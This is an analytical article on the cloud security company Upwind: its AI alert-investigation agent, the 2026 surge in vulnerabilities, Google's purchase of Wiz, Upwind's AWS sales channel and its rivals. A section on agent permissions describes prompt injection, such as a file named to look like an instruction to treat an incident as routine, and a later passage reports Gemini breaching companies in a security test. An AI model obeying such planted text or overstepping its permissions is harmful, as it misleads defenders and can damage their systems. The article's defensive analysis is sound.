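The vendors' figures mostly concern speed. Google Cloud says its investigation agent has handled more than 5 million alerts and cut a typical 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds. On Upwind's product page, a security director at the media company IAC credits Blue with cutting work "from hours to minutes". These claims are believable, since software can run many searches at once, but they don't measure how often the verdicts are right. Wiz says its Red Agent found hundreds of critical risks in systems that others had tested for years, but that count doesn't measure accuracy either.

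Customer praise can also be too generous. In another quote on Upwind's page, a security chief at the restaurant chain CAVA says Upwind's alerts include "no false positives", but "false positive" is one of the three verdicts that Upwind built Blue to give.

Speed still matters when staff can't keep up. Suppose the retailer gets 70 incidents a day and each takes half an hour to investigate. Two analysts working eight hours each can investigate 32, leaving 38 unread. If they chose at random, they would miss more than half of the real attacks. An agent that examined all 70 but wrongly dismissed 10% of the real attacks would miss far fewer. The true gap is smaller because analysts start with the most alarming incidents, but it is still fairer to compare the agent with a busy team than with a perfect investigator.

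The agent's mistakes may be harder to correct, however. Staff may still find an unread incident in the queue, but they have a reason not to look again at one that Blue has labelled a false positive, with a list of evidence.

The retailer could test Blue on 200 old incidents, including 20 confirmed attacks. Even if Blue recognised all 20, it could still miss up to about 14% of similar attacks, at 95% confidence. That would be good enough to let Blue decide what staff should read first, but not to let it close incidents on its own. Staff should also keep checking a sample of the incidents Blue dismisses, since attackers' methods will change.

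### How much an agent should be allowed to do

Prompt injection threatens the defenders' agents as well. Attackers choose the names of their files and websites and the contents of the requests they send, and some of that text can end up in the evidence Blue reads. An attacker could give a file a name that looks like an instruction to treat the incident as routine maintenance. If Blue can only read data, the worst result is a wrong verdict, but an attacker who misleads an agent that can also stop programs or change permissions might be able to shut down the retailer's website.

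Upwind says its software helps "people and agents" contain threats immediately, but in Michelucci's account, Blue's work ends with a verdict and a report. Customers should find out which permissions each agent receives. Blue needs broad access to read data but no permission to change it, and Green can propose code without permission to approve its own changes.

The approval step is a weak safeguard if it is only an instruction to ask first, because prompt injection works by making a model ignore its instructions. A rule in the retailer's code storage that rejects any change without an engineer's approval would hold even if an attacker had complete control of Green. Upwind's description doesn't specify which kind of safeguard Green uses.

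Requiring approval for everything is risky too, because approval can come too late. The support agent's export took six seconds, so no person could have approved a response in time. Google Cloud is previewing a compromise in which AI agents gather evidence and reason about an alert, while fixed, pre-written procedures help contain the attack. The retailer could let one such procedure automatically pause the support agent's session when the agent tries to send many customers' records to a new address. A false alarm would interrupt one shopper's conversation, and staff could restart it within minutes.

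## Whether AI has increased the need for cloud security

When Upwind announced the Series C, it gave AI as a main reason for companies to buy its software. Upwind argued that attackers use AI to run larger and more sophisticated attacks, that employees build new applications with language models, and that AI agents now work on their own inside companies. If Upwind is right, AI increases both the number of attacks and the number of systems that need protection.

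The claim that AI has increased the need for cloud security supports a $3.8 billion valuation only if people are finding more flaws, attackers are using more of them, companies' own AI is adding to the danger, and customers are responding by buying products like Upwind's. The evidence is strong for the first of these and much weaker for the last.

### More flaws found

*Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the world's vulnerability-numbering bodies had recorded more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The figure comes from VulnCheck, an American company that sells vulnerability data. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) cites the website CVE.ICU, which counted 97,664 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 112,000.

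Most of the increase came within a few months. Google researchers counted 5,045 new vulnerabilities in January and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Microsoft was fixing about 100 flaws a month a year ago and fixed 1,093 in November (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). In October, it fixed more than 1,400, more than in all of 2020, its previous record year. Microsoft credits large language models for the volume (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*).

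AI's share of the worldwide increase is less certain. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, quoted by KIberblick, says AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing", which is an expert's judgement rather than a count. His colleague Patrick Garrity combined two lists of flaws credited to AI and got only 1,061. Other figures in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) imply about 35,000 new vulnerabilities in the first half of the year, so about 3% were credited to AI. The true share is surely higher, since many records omit how the flaw was found.

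Some of the growth in CVEs also comes from changes in how vulnerabilities are recorded, which don't make servers less safe. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions that numbering bodies cleared their backlogs and that security notices rose on GitHub, the code-sharing site. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities, more organizations can now issue CVE numbers.

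Many of the new flaws don't affect cloud workloads either. A bug in Outlook, for example, doesn't threaten a photo program on a Linux server. But AI is also finding flaws in software that cloud workloads depend on. Anthropic (2026) lists vulnerabilities that its Claude models discovered, including flaws in the web server nginx, in runc, which starts containers, and in ImageMagick, a free program for editing pictures. The ImageMagick flaw is quite similar to the invented example of the bicycle shop's flawed photo library.

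### More flaws exploited

If attackers exploit a constant share of flaws, the number they exploit doubles when the number of flaws doubles. At 1.4%, they would exploit about 674 of 48,150 flaws and about 1,403 of 100,222, which was VulnCheck's count on 13 November. KIberblick reports that the share in VulnCheck's data has stayed near 1.4%, with 1,363 exploited flaws so far in 2026.

VulnCheck's own reports don't show a steady share, though. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counts 884 flaws that attackers were first seen using in 2025, about 1.8% of the 48,150 recorded that year. Garrity found that the share peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. In that half-year, the number of new vulnerabilities rose by 45%, but newly exploited ones by only 10%.

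| Count of exploited flaws | 2025 | 2026 | Change in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, from Garrity | 884 | 495 in six months | Up 12% |
| Google, from Greig | 127 | 141 in eight months | Up 67% |
| VulnCheck, from KIberblick | 884 | 1,363 in ten and a half months | Up 78%, if both years use the same method |

The last row is doubtful. It would mean attackers started using 868 more flaws between July and mid-November, at more than twice the monthly rate of the first half. Zero Day Clock combines several catalogues, including VulnCheck's, and had only 674 listings for the first eight months. Attacks may have jumped in the autumn, but the 1,363 is more likely a count of something else.

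CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports 422 exploited flaws in 2025, also citing VulnCheck. That count covers only flaws published in 2025, while the figure of 884 includes older ones that attackers first used that year.

Google's count is harder to dismiss. It is narrower than VulnCheck's, and it includes July and August, when the number of new vulnerabilities peaked. But Garrity found that attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in early 2026, close to his figures of 194 and 196 for the two previous years. The evidence seems to suggest an increase of between a tenth and two-thirds, though people often discover attacks months after they happen.

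Attackers have also become faster. According to Garrity, the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The Google researchers suspect that attackers use AI to compare software before and after a fix, which can reveal the flaw. Greig describes a flaw in BeyondTrust software that a security company's AI agent found. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups were using it within seven days.

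Companies may now be patching flaws too slowly. Infosecurity Magazine, citing the ratings company Moody's, reported in October that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. A company that needed 90 days would have finished a month before the median attack in 2025, but ten days after it in early 2026. The comparison is rough because the patching and attack figures may cover different flaws.

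That gap is an argument for monitoring software while it runs. But a sensor is most valuable when attackers use a flaw before it is published, because a scanner then has nothing to look for. Such attacks have not become more common. Garrity's percentages work out to about 116 flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with an average of 128 per half-year in 2025.

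AI has also produced many exploits that don't work. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 published exploits and write-ups by mid-August, a pace about 40% faster than in 2025. VulnCheck most often rejected GitHub repositories because they contained no exploit code.

In its article on the Series C, Globes reports that AI uncovered a major flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, and that state-backed hackers then used AI to attack it. It says the flaw affected about 70% of all websites, but doesn't give a CVE number, the affected versions or a source for the attacks. The 70% figure is also close to the share of websites that use PHP at all, and few flaws affect every version and setup of a language. The report has too little detail to count as evidence that AI has made attacks more common.

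### What a longer list is worth to Upwind

Upwind could benefit from the large increase in new flaws even if attackers ignored them. If the retailer's 10,000 findings and its short list of 40 both doubled, checking the full list would take 3,333 hours instead of 1,667, and checking the short list would take about 13 hours instead of seven. Filtering would then save twice as much time.

This is probably the best part of Upwind's argument about AI. It assumes only that the number of findings is growing, which nobody disputes. The falling share of flaws that attackers exploit makes it stronger, because security teams working through an unfiltered list waste more of their effort.

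But the retailer could also rank its findings more cheaply. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, publishes a free catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. In October, Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Krebs that CISA had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to it so far in 2026, and advised companies to fix those first. That was less than 1% of the more than 4,000 that Microsoft had fixed by then.

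CISA also issued a directive in June that sets repair deadlines for US government agencies. KIberblick explains that the deadline depends on whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how much control the attack would give. Only the first of these depends on the customer's own systems, and snapshot scanning can usually determine it.

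CISA's catalogue misses many exploited flaws. VulnCheck runs real, deliberately vulnerable machines as bait, and in the first half of 2026 attackers used 61 newly exploited flaws against them. Garrity reports that only 12 of the 61 were in CISA's catalogue. VulnCheck offers its own larger catalogue for free, so this gap doesn't prove that a company needs to pay for ranking. A busy security team might still pay to have the catalogues and its own cloud data in one place.

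The software that attackers target also limits what Upwind can sell. A third of the newly exploited flaws were in content management systems, which run websites, and many of those were in WordPress add-ons. A sensor can monitor a WordPress server, but it usually can't run on a sealed router or firewall. Edge and security appliances such as these accounted for 14% of the exploited flaws in Google's count.

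### Flaws that nobody has fixed yet

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies and open-source developers use its Mythos model to search for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software and reports the flaws it finds to the people who maintain the code. The results suggest that AI now finds flaws much faster than people can fix them.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes Garrity's critical review of Anthropic's public register. Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Anthropic puts the number of fixes at 629.

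KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 629 are all the flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, including the 217 that also have the status "fixed" in the register. The higher number is the better measure of safety, since a fix works regardless of the flaw's listed status. But it is only 12% of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported by 2 November, leaving nearly 4,500 without a known fix.

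Some of those 4,500 aren't real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without a check by an outside firm, and warns that they may include false positives. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, had assessed 25 reports by early November and rejected 19. The other six were of low severity. Anthropic puts its accuracy at 94.2%, but that figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the nearly 38,000 its models have produced.

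The backlog is still growing. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings to the register between early September and early November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. Duplicates rose from two to 1,670, which Garrity takes as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while the reports wait. If he is right, attackers could find them too.

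The retailer can't patch a known flaw that has no fix, and a scanner won't list the flaw if it has no CVE number yet. A sensor might still detect the attack by its effects, which is a good argument for runtime monitoring in principle, but attackers have made little use of such flaws so far. Of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, it knows of only two that attackers have exploited. Across all AI-found flaws, Garrity counted 14 exploited out of 1,061, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general.

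### Attacks on companies' own AI

Attackers have also started to break into AI tools. Of the 495 flaws that attackers began using in the first half of 2026, Garrity counted 28 in AI products, or about 6%.

The most detailed case involves LangFlow, a tool for building AI agents and automated workflows. Attackers got into VulnCheck's bait machines through two flaws in LangFlow and collected login details, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude. They also installed cryptocurrency-mining software and tried to reach other machines. Because the machines were bait, the case is evidence of what attackers try, not of any company's losses.

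Runtime monitoring would probably have helped here, because a LangFlow container that starts mining cryptocurrency and contacting other servers is behaving very differently from its baseline. Neither flaw was in CISA's catalogue, so a company that relied on that catalogue alone could have left both unfixed. As with a stolen cloud key, though, a sensor would miss a thief who used the collected logins from another computer. Keeping LangFlow off the open internet would also have blocked many such attacks, and a company doesn't need a sensor to find an exposed tool.

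AI systems sometimes carry out break-ins themselves. The Record, the news site that published Greig's article, reported in September that Google's Gemini had breached three companies during a security test. A sensor at one of those companies could have recorded the break-in just as it would record one by a person. A sensor at Google might have recorded the test machines contacting outside systems, but cutting those machines off from the internet would have been a more reliable safeguard than an alert.

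However, a security test by an AI developer is very different from a shop's use of a support agent. The case that Elastic traced to a coding agent is closer to everyday office work, and existing controls on the computer blocked that attempt. These incidents show that AI tools need protection, but not that every company needs a new product to protect them.

### Whether customers are paying because of AI

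Upwind's growth is the most direct evidence of demand, but it is hard to say how much of that growth comes from AI. ARR probably rose from about $20 million to about $80 million in the first ten months of 2026. If it had grown at the 28% yearly rate that Frost & Sullivan forecast for the market, it would have reached less than $25 million. The other $55 million or so must have come from customers who chose Upwind over its rivals, or from a market that grew much faster than expected. Fear of AI could explain faster market growth, but customers could also have chosen Upwind for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a better product or a weakened rival.

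The timing suggests that Upwind's newest AI products weren't the main cause of the year's growth in ARR. AI DR, which detects attacks on AI agents, went on general release on 30 July. ARR was probably about $60 million by the end of August, so Upwind had added about two-thirds of the year's increase by then. Nearly all of that came before AI DR could have brought in much money. The AI inventory is older and could have contributed more, but Upwind doesn't publish revenue by product.

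The customer comments in Upwind's announcement don't settle the question either. They come from security managers at Confluent, HedgeServ and Ping, none of whom mentions AI. Michael Cannizzo of HedgeServ said the product gave HedgeServ "visibility into what is actually running", which would also have been a reason to buy it in 2023. Three quotes are a tiny sample, but Upwind chose them for an announcement about AI and could presumably have picked ones that mentioned it.

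Venture funding is an even less direct measure. The third-quarter total that CTech counted reflects what investors expect, not what customers spend. The funding may also create some of the demand it is supposed to measure, because companies like Upwind spend part of it on salespeople who tell customers about the dangers of AI.

### How AI could reduce the demand

AI could also make software safer before it reaches a customer's cloud. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude found 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. According to APNIC, Mozilla's use of AI shows that a team can find and fix hundreds of bugs in a single release.

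If this spreads, the surge in new vulnerabilities could be temporary. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the world's software contains 400,000 undiscovered flaws and programmers add 50,000 a year. If people find 100,000 a year, the backlog would last eight years. If AI raises discoveries to 200,000 a year, it would run out in less than three, and discoveries would then fall to 50,000 a year, roughly the 2025 level. AI-written code could add new flaws faster than people did. But Upwind's valuation depends on growth into the 2030s, and the long lists of vulnerabilities that make its filters so useful today could be shorter by then.

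Better code wouldn't close a public storage bucket, cancel a stolen key or reduce a support agent's permissions. Customers also have to install the fixes, and Anthropic notes that a released patch isn't necessarily in wide use. Easier repairs would therefore weaken the case for ranking flaws more than the case for checking settings or detecting attacks.

The companies that build AI models could also take some of the business. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) offers open-source projects free, regular scans by the company's strongest models. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that Anthropic has also reorganized defenders' access to its bug-finding models into three tiers. For now, these services compete mainly with tools that search code. They don't identify which of the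 retailer's 500 workloads runs the flawed library or what that workload can reach, although an AI company could work with a cloud provider to get that information.

Nearly everyone who publishes figures on this subject has something to sell. Upwind and Google sell cloud security, and Anthropic sells the models that find the flaws. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest in its view that the impact of AI has been "real but modest", although security companies usually benefit from alarming their customers. It sells data that helps customers decide which flaws to fix first, so, like Upwind, it profits from the idea that most flaws don't matter. KIberblick notes that VulnCheck ended its critique of Glasswing with an advertisement for its own product.

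## Rivals and sales channels after Google bought Wiz

The two common explanations for Upwind's growth are AI and Google's purchase of Wiz, Upwind's best-known rival. According to the second, some customers and cloud providers then wanted a supplier that Google didn't own. The purchase certainly helped Upwind get Amazon's attention, but whether customers are leaving Wiz is much less clear.

### Google's purchase and its promise

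Google agreed in March 2025 to pay $32 billion in cash for Wiz, its largest acquisition. The US Department of Justice finished its review that November, according to Tech Monitor's *EC approves $32bn Google-Wiz deal after market investigation*. The European Commission approved the deal on 10 February 2026, and it closed on 11 March. Cleary Gottlieb, which advised Google on competition law, lists Australia, Israel and Saudi Arabia among the other countries that cleared the deal (*Google Completes $32 Billion Acquisition of Wiz*, 2026).

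Wiz had marketed itself as independent of the large cloud providers and able to work on all of their clouds. SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, warned in *Google to absorb a key player in cloud security* that Google could absorb this neutral product into its own business. Google (2026) promised that Wiz would keep its brand and stay available on Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud. In *Welcoming Wiz to Google Cloud*, Kurian (2026), who runs Google Cloud, extended the promise to customers' own data centres. He also wrote that Google Cloud's marketplace would keep selling other companies' security products.

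According to the European Commission's *Commission approves Google's acquisition of Wiz*, customers could switch to several credible competitors if Google broke such a promise by bundling Wiz with its own products or stopping it from working on other clouds. The Commission also found that the data Google would gain about rival clouds was not commercially sensitive, and that other security companies could generally get it too.

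The European Commission approved the acquisition without conditions, so Google made the Commission no binding commitment to keep Wiz working with other clouds. Google still has a good commercial reason to do so. Amazon and Microsoft both have larger shares of the cloud market, as EU competition chief Teresa Ribera pointed out in Reuters' *Google secures EU antitrust approval for $32 billion Wiz acquisition* (2026), and Wiz would lose many customers if it worked only on Google's cloud.

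### Why Amazon would want to sell Upwind

A retailer that runs on AWS and uses Wiz now pays Google for security, and Google's promise doesn't change that. Amazon's salespeople would presumably rather recommend another vendor.

Globes reported in June that Amazon had signed an agreement with Upwind under which Amazon's sales staff earn a commission on Upwind's product similar to what they earn on Amazon's own. Only the US data company Databricks had such an arrangement before. Industry insiders described it to the newspaper as "acquiring the Israeli company without actually buying it". Globes also reported that Microsoft's salespeople had recently begun to market Upwind through Microsoft's marketplace.

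Amazon's role is better documented than Microsoft's. AWS has publicly described selling jointly with Upwind, though it hasn't confirmed the commission. The evidence for Microsoft's role comes from Globes, which wrote in June that Microsoft had made "no dramatic moves" and in September that it had signed an enhanced agreement.

Globes also gives different dates for the Amazon agreement. In June it wrote that the agreement came shortly before the Wiz deal, when everyone already expected the deal to go through, but in October it wrote that the partnerships followed the acquisition. Early 2026 seems most likely, because Amazon launched a sales programme that included Upwind 13 days before Google closed the purchase.

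AWS says instead that it chose Upwind because customers kept naming it. Shachar gives a similar account in Globes, saying that Amazon interviewed many cloud security companies, and that the world's largest digital bank, recycling company and car rental company all told Amazon they had picked Upwind. If so, Upwind had won some large customers before Amazon's sales staff got involved. Globes' explanation could also be true, since Amazon may have wanted an alternative to Wiz and then asked its customers which one was good.

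### How a sale through AWS works

A cloud marketplace is an online shop where a cloud provider's customers can buy other companies' software and pay for it on their cloud bill. TrendAI (2026), the business division of the security company Trend Micro, announced in August that it had passed $1 billion in sales through one such marketplace, AWS Marketplace.

Upwind has an ordinary listing there, with a free trial, but it is more closely linked to AWS Security Hub, where AWS customers view their security findings. In February, AWS (2026) launched Security Hub Extended, a plan through which it also sells other companies' products. The plan started with 14 partners and had 23 by August, according to Fuller, who directs AWS's security services.

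A purchase goes roughly like this:

1. The customer selects Upwind inside Security Hub, where the price is public.
2. AWS acts as the seller of record, so the customer buys from AWS and not directly from Upwind.
3. AWS adds the month's charge to the customer's usual bill. SecurityWeek reports that a customer gets one invoice for all the partners' products, but pays for each product separately.
4. The customer can stop at any time, or negotiate a "private offer" with a lower price in return for a commitment.

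AWS publishes Upwind's list prices. The monthly price per server is $3.75 for Cloud Security (which includes snapshot scanning), $7.00 for Sensors and $5.25 for Shift Left (which checks software before release). Eighteen container images or twelve serverless functions count as one server. If the bicycle retailer has 200 servers, all three products would cost it $3,200 a month, or $38,400 a year.

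The purchase may cost the retailer nothing extra. Large customers often promise AWS a minimum amount of spending in exchange for a discount. Suppose the retailer has promised to spend $1 million this year but is on course to spend $940,000. It would owe AWS the remaining $60,000 anyway. Purchases through Security Hub Extended can count towards the commitment, so the retailer could pay for Upwind out of that $60,000. Buying directly from Upwind would cost it another $38,400. Ordinary marketplace purchases can often count too, so this benefit helps Upwind less against rivals that also sell through AWS.

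Joint selling probably matters more than billing. An Amazon salesperson who already knows the retailer can introduce Upwind, and Upwind can bring its own prospects to Amazon. AWS wrote in August that Upwind had closed more deals through the plan than any other partner, and that the two companies were closing "multi-million dollar deals together". It didn't say how many deals there were or how long the contracts ran. Length matters because a $3 million contract over three years adds only $1 million to Upwind's ARR.

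AWS doesn't publish what it keeps from these sales. Its standard marketplace fee for software subscriptions has been 3% since 2024, and less for very large private deals, but a plan in which AWS resells the product and pays its own staff to promote it could cost Upwind more. Investors would want to know the real terms because the difference could be millions of dollars a year. If, hypothetically, half of Upwind's $80 million of ARR came through AWS, a 3% fee would cost $1.2 million a year, and an assumed 20% fee would cost $8 million.

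Pay-as-you-go sales also make ARR less dependable. A customer without a contract can leave next month, and a company that includes such customers in ARR has to multiply a recent month's bill by twelve. Upwind hasn't disclosed how much of its ARR comes from these customers. Revenue from the private offers is more dependable, and the large deals that AWS describes probably use them.

### Whether customers are leaving Wiz

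Upwind has not named a customer that left Wiz because Google bought it. The closest public case comes from AWS, which describes a large company that replaced its cloud security platform with Upwind but names neither the company nor the old product. The deciding factors were visibility into running software and simpler pricing. AWS doesn't mention Google's ownership of Wiz.

The customers in Upwind's October announcement don't clearly identify a rival product either. Russ Kirby, head of security at Ping, praised "visibility into live workloads rather than a snapshot", which sounds like a comparison with an older kind of product, possibly Wiz but also possibly one of many others.

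At least one consultancy expects customers to switch from Wiz to Upwind. ControlPlane sells a service on AWS Marketplace, the *Upwind Migration Accelerator*, that helps companies run Upwind alongside Wiz, compare the results and plan a move. A second listing, the *Upwind Enterprise Migration Program*, is for companies that use Wiz across many teams or cloud accounts. The listings suggest that customers have asked about switching, but a listing costs little to post and neither one reports a completed move.

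Wiz also appears to be growing. CRN's *Google CEO* quotes Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, as saying in April that Wiz's performance "has exceeded our expectations", but Google had then owned Wiz for less than two months. In July, Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that nearly 90% of Wiz customers used its AI-powered features, and that the number of AI workloads on Google's security platform had risen more than 45% in a quarter. Neither figure measures how many customers Wiz gained or lost, and Google doesn't report Wiz's revenue separately.

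Wiz could be growing and still losing some customers to Upwind, because Wiz is much larger. Upwind added about $60 million of ARR between January and October. Even if all of it had come from former Wiz customers, Wiz would have lost 6% of its ARR, assuming it started 2026 with $1 billion, the level it was approaching a year earlier. A fast-growing company could replace that within months. Still, "vacuum" is too strong a word for what Wiz left behind, since Globes, which uses it, also reports that Wiz is growing significantly.

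Globes put Upwind's ARR at $30 million in early June, about $10 million more than in January. ARR then grew by about $50 million in less than five months, so the average monthly increase went from roughly $2 million to more than $10 million. Some of this jump could be an error, since the June figure may have been a few months old when Globes printed it.

If the figures are right, the jump fits the Amazon explanation quite well, because Amazon began selling Upwind through Security Hub at the end of February and large companies often take months to approve a new security product. But the number of newly published flaws also peaked in the summer, and Upwind released AI DR at the end of July. It is more plausible that AI products contributed to the year's growth if that growth came late than if it was steady.

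Globes also reports strong demand for two Israeli startups, Sweet Security and Echo, after the Wiz sale. Sweet competes directly with both Wiz and Upwind. Echo mainly supplies container images rebuilt without known flaws, which companies can use alongside Wiz. Its growth therefore suggests that customers are buying more cloud security in general.

Google's purchase of Wiz probably helped Upwind mainly by giving it access to Amazon's sales force. To show that the purchase also drove customers away from Wiz, Upwind would have to publish how many of its new customers had used Wiz, and how many of those run mostly on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. Companies that run on Google's cloud have less reason to object to Google as a supplier, so if they were switching just as often, the cause would more likely be Upwind's product than the purchase.

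### Depending on a partner that is also a rival

AWS calls Upwind a direct competitor. AWS Security Hub's basic plan checks cloud settings and scans servers for flaws, and for an extra fee AWS also analyzes events from running servers and containers. These features overlap with two of the three products Upwind sells through AWS.

AWS's security products increasingly overlap with those of independent companies. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that AWS had extended Security Hub to Microsoft Azure and to AI workloads, and AWS's price list now includes Google's cloud as well. Coverage of several clouds used to be a good reason to buy from an independent company.

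Customers must also turn on AWS's basic plan before they can buy anything through the Extended plan, and they pay for both. Every customer who buys Upwind this way already has a cheaper alternative to part of it, so Upwind has to keep showing that its version is worth the extra money, especially when customers want to cut spending.

AWS can promote other companies too. "There's nothing exclusive here," Fuller said in IT Brew's *Security platform at AWS is way for vendors, customers to work together* (2026). In May, AWS announced a second company in the cloud category, Native Security, in *Security Hub Extended expands to 21 curated partner solutions across 9 categories* (2026). Native costs $3.75 per server, the same as Upwind's Cloud Security, and new customers get a 30-day free trial. Native focuses on setting and enforcing security rules, so it competes with only part of Upwind's product.

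ChannelE2E asked about dependence on AWS, and Fuller replied that the plan was modular and optional. That is reassuring for customers, who can drop a product they don't like, but less so for Upwind, because AWS issues the invoices and could promote another supplier to the same customers.

The partnership could also ease the old problem of getting sensors installed. AWS is working on installing partners' sensors automatically, using the mechanism that already installs its own runtime monitoring. This would save Upwind's customers a lot of work, but AWS would control the mechanism and could offer it to every other partner with a sensor.

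AWS has reasons to treat Upwind well. It earns money when a customer buys Upwind, and more when the customer stays on AWS, while a customer who chooses Wiz sends money to Google. Upwind also has other routes to customers, since it supports Azure and Oracle and even lists Google Cloud as a partner on its website. But if most of its new sales come to depend on Amazon's staff, its claim to be independent of the big cloud providers will be weaker.

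### The rivals now have sensors too

Upwind's emphasis on runtime evidence set it apart more clearly when it started than it does now. According to Globes, Upwind and Wiz began in slightly different areas and came to overlap as each added products.

| Company | What it collects | How it reaches customers |
|---|---|---|
| Upwind | Sensor data first, with snapshot scans and cloud logs | Its own sales staff, and jointly with AWS |
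| Wiz | Snapshot scans first, with a sensor added in 2023 | Its own and Google Cloud's sales staff, and other clouds' marketplaces |
| Palo Alto Networks | Both sensor data and snapshot scans | As part of a large suite that also covers networks and identities |
| CrowdStrike | Data from one sensor for laptops, servers and containers, plus checks of cloud settings | To companies that already use it on laptops, and through Security Hub |
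| Datadog | Performance data and security events from the same installed software, with snapshot scans | To engineers who already use its monitoring |
| Sweet Security | Sensor data first | As a runtime-focused alternative to the large suites |

Every company in the table offers a sensor, so having one no longer sets Upwind apart. Kurian writes that Wiz can protect AI workloads at runtime and help security teams stop attacks in progress, two capabilities Upwind also advertises.

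Wiz and Upwind may still differ in how much each product relies on its sensor. A Wiz customer can get a useful product on the first day without installing anything, and might never install the sensor widely. Upwind built its ranking of flaws around sensor data. This should give better results on machines with the sensor, but no published test compares the two products on the same machines.

The retailer could run its own test, as ControlPlane proposes. If it already knew of 50 dangerous findings, it could check how many of them each product put on its short list. A result of 40 against 25 would be a good reason to switch, but 32 against 29 could easily be luck, and the cost of switching would matter more.

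Many companies already run CrowdStrike's or Datadog's software on every server, an advantage that such a test wouldn't measure. A Datadog customer can add security features without asking engineers to install something new. This is probably part of why Datadog wanted to buy Upwind. Once a customer has installed Upwind's sensors, the same reluctance to install new software protects Upwind.

Upwind's list price is lower than CrowdStrike's for smaller customers. For 200 cloud servers, CrowdStrike charges $21.25 per server per month, or $4,250 in total, while Upwind's Cloud Security and Sensors together cost $10.75 per server, or $2,150. But CrowdStrike's price falls to $9.25 per server at about 2,800 servers. The two packages don't contain the same features, and large customers rarely pay list prices.

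### One broad platform or several specialist tools

Upwind has responded to its rivals by selling more kinds of products. Its website now lists tools for checking code, cloud settings, identities, data, APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data) and AI. Shachar told Globes that customers who bought the runtime product kept asking for related ones. He argues that companies that stuck to a single product were "left out of the game" once Palo Alto Networks and Wiz had taught customers to expect everything in one place. His examples include Lacework, which reached a valuation of $8 billion before it "simply fell apart".

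Lacework sold a fairly broad cloud security product itself, so it isn't an ideal example. Its fall is better evidence that a high valuation doesn't protect a company in this market, and that is less comforting for Upwind's investors.

The technical case for a single platform is that dangerous findings often depend on several kinds of data. If three unconnected tools each recorded one part of the attack on the retailer's support agent, they might produce three minor alerts that nobody reads.

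AWS offers another way to connect separate tools. Products in Security Hub Extended report their findings in a shared format, and Security Hub combines them. Fuller gives the example of an attack that becomes clear only when AWS links a CrowdStrike warning about a machine, a stolen credential found by AWS itself, and unusual data access recorded by Cyera, a data security company. If this works well, customers can pick the best tool for each job and still see how the findings relate, so Upwind's most promising sales channel also gives them a reason not to buy everything from Upwind.

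Upwind's broad platform would cost the retailer less than a specialist tool. Upwind includes AI DR in its $7 sensor product, so covering 200 servers would cost $1,400 a month. Oligo, which specialises in protecting AI while it runs, charges $46 per server through the same AWS plan, with a minimum of 100 servers. Even if only 20 of the retailer's servers ran AI, it would pay Oligo $4,600 a month. Oligo might catch attacks that Upwind misses, which could justify the price for a bank with hundreds of AI agents, but probably not for a retailer with one support chatbot.

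Large security companies have been buying AI security specialists to add to their platforms. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, CrowdStrike bought Pangea, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security and Check Point bought Lakera. Upwind did the same on a smaller scale when it bought Aegis. For a startup with good technology and few customers, selling early can make more sense than competing with a feature that larger rivals include at little extra cost.

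Because of these purchases, customers who choose a specialist to avoid depending on a large supplier may also end up with the large supplier anyway. In May, AWS announced the identity security company CyberArk as a partner. Palo Alto Networks now owns CyberArk, and Palo Alto's name is on the identity product in AWS's current price list.

Upwind's customers face a similar risk, because a cloud provider could buy Upwind too. A sale to Datadog would have kept Upwind independent of the cloud providers, since Datadog doesn't rent out servers. But the investors are hoping for a sale on the scale of Wiz's, and the few companies that can pay $32 billion include Amazon, Microsoft and Google.
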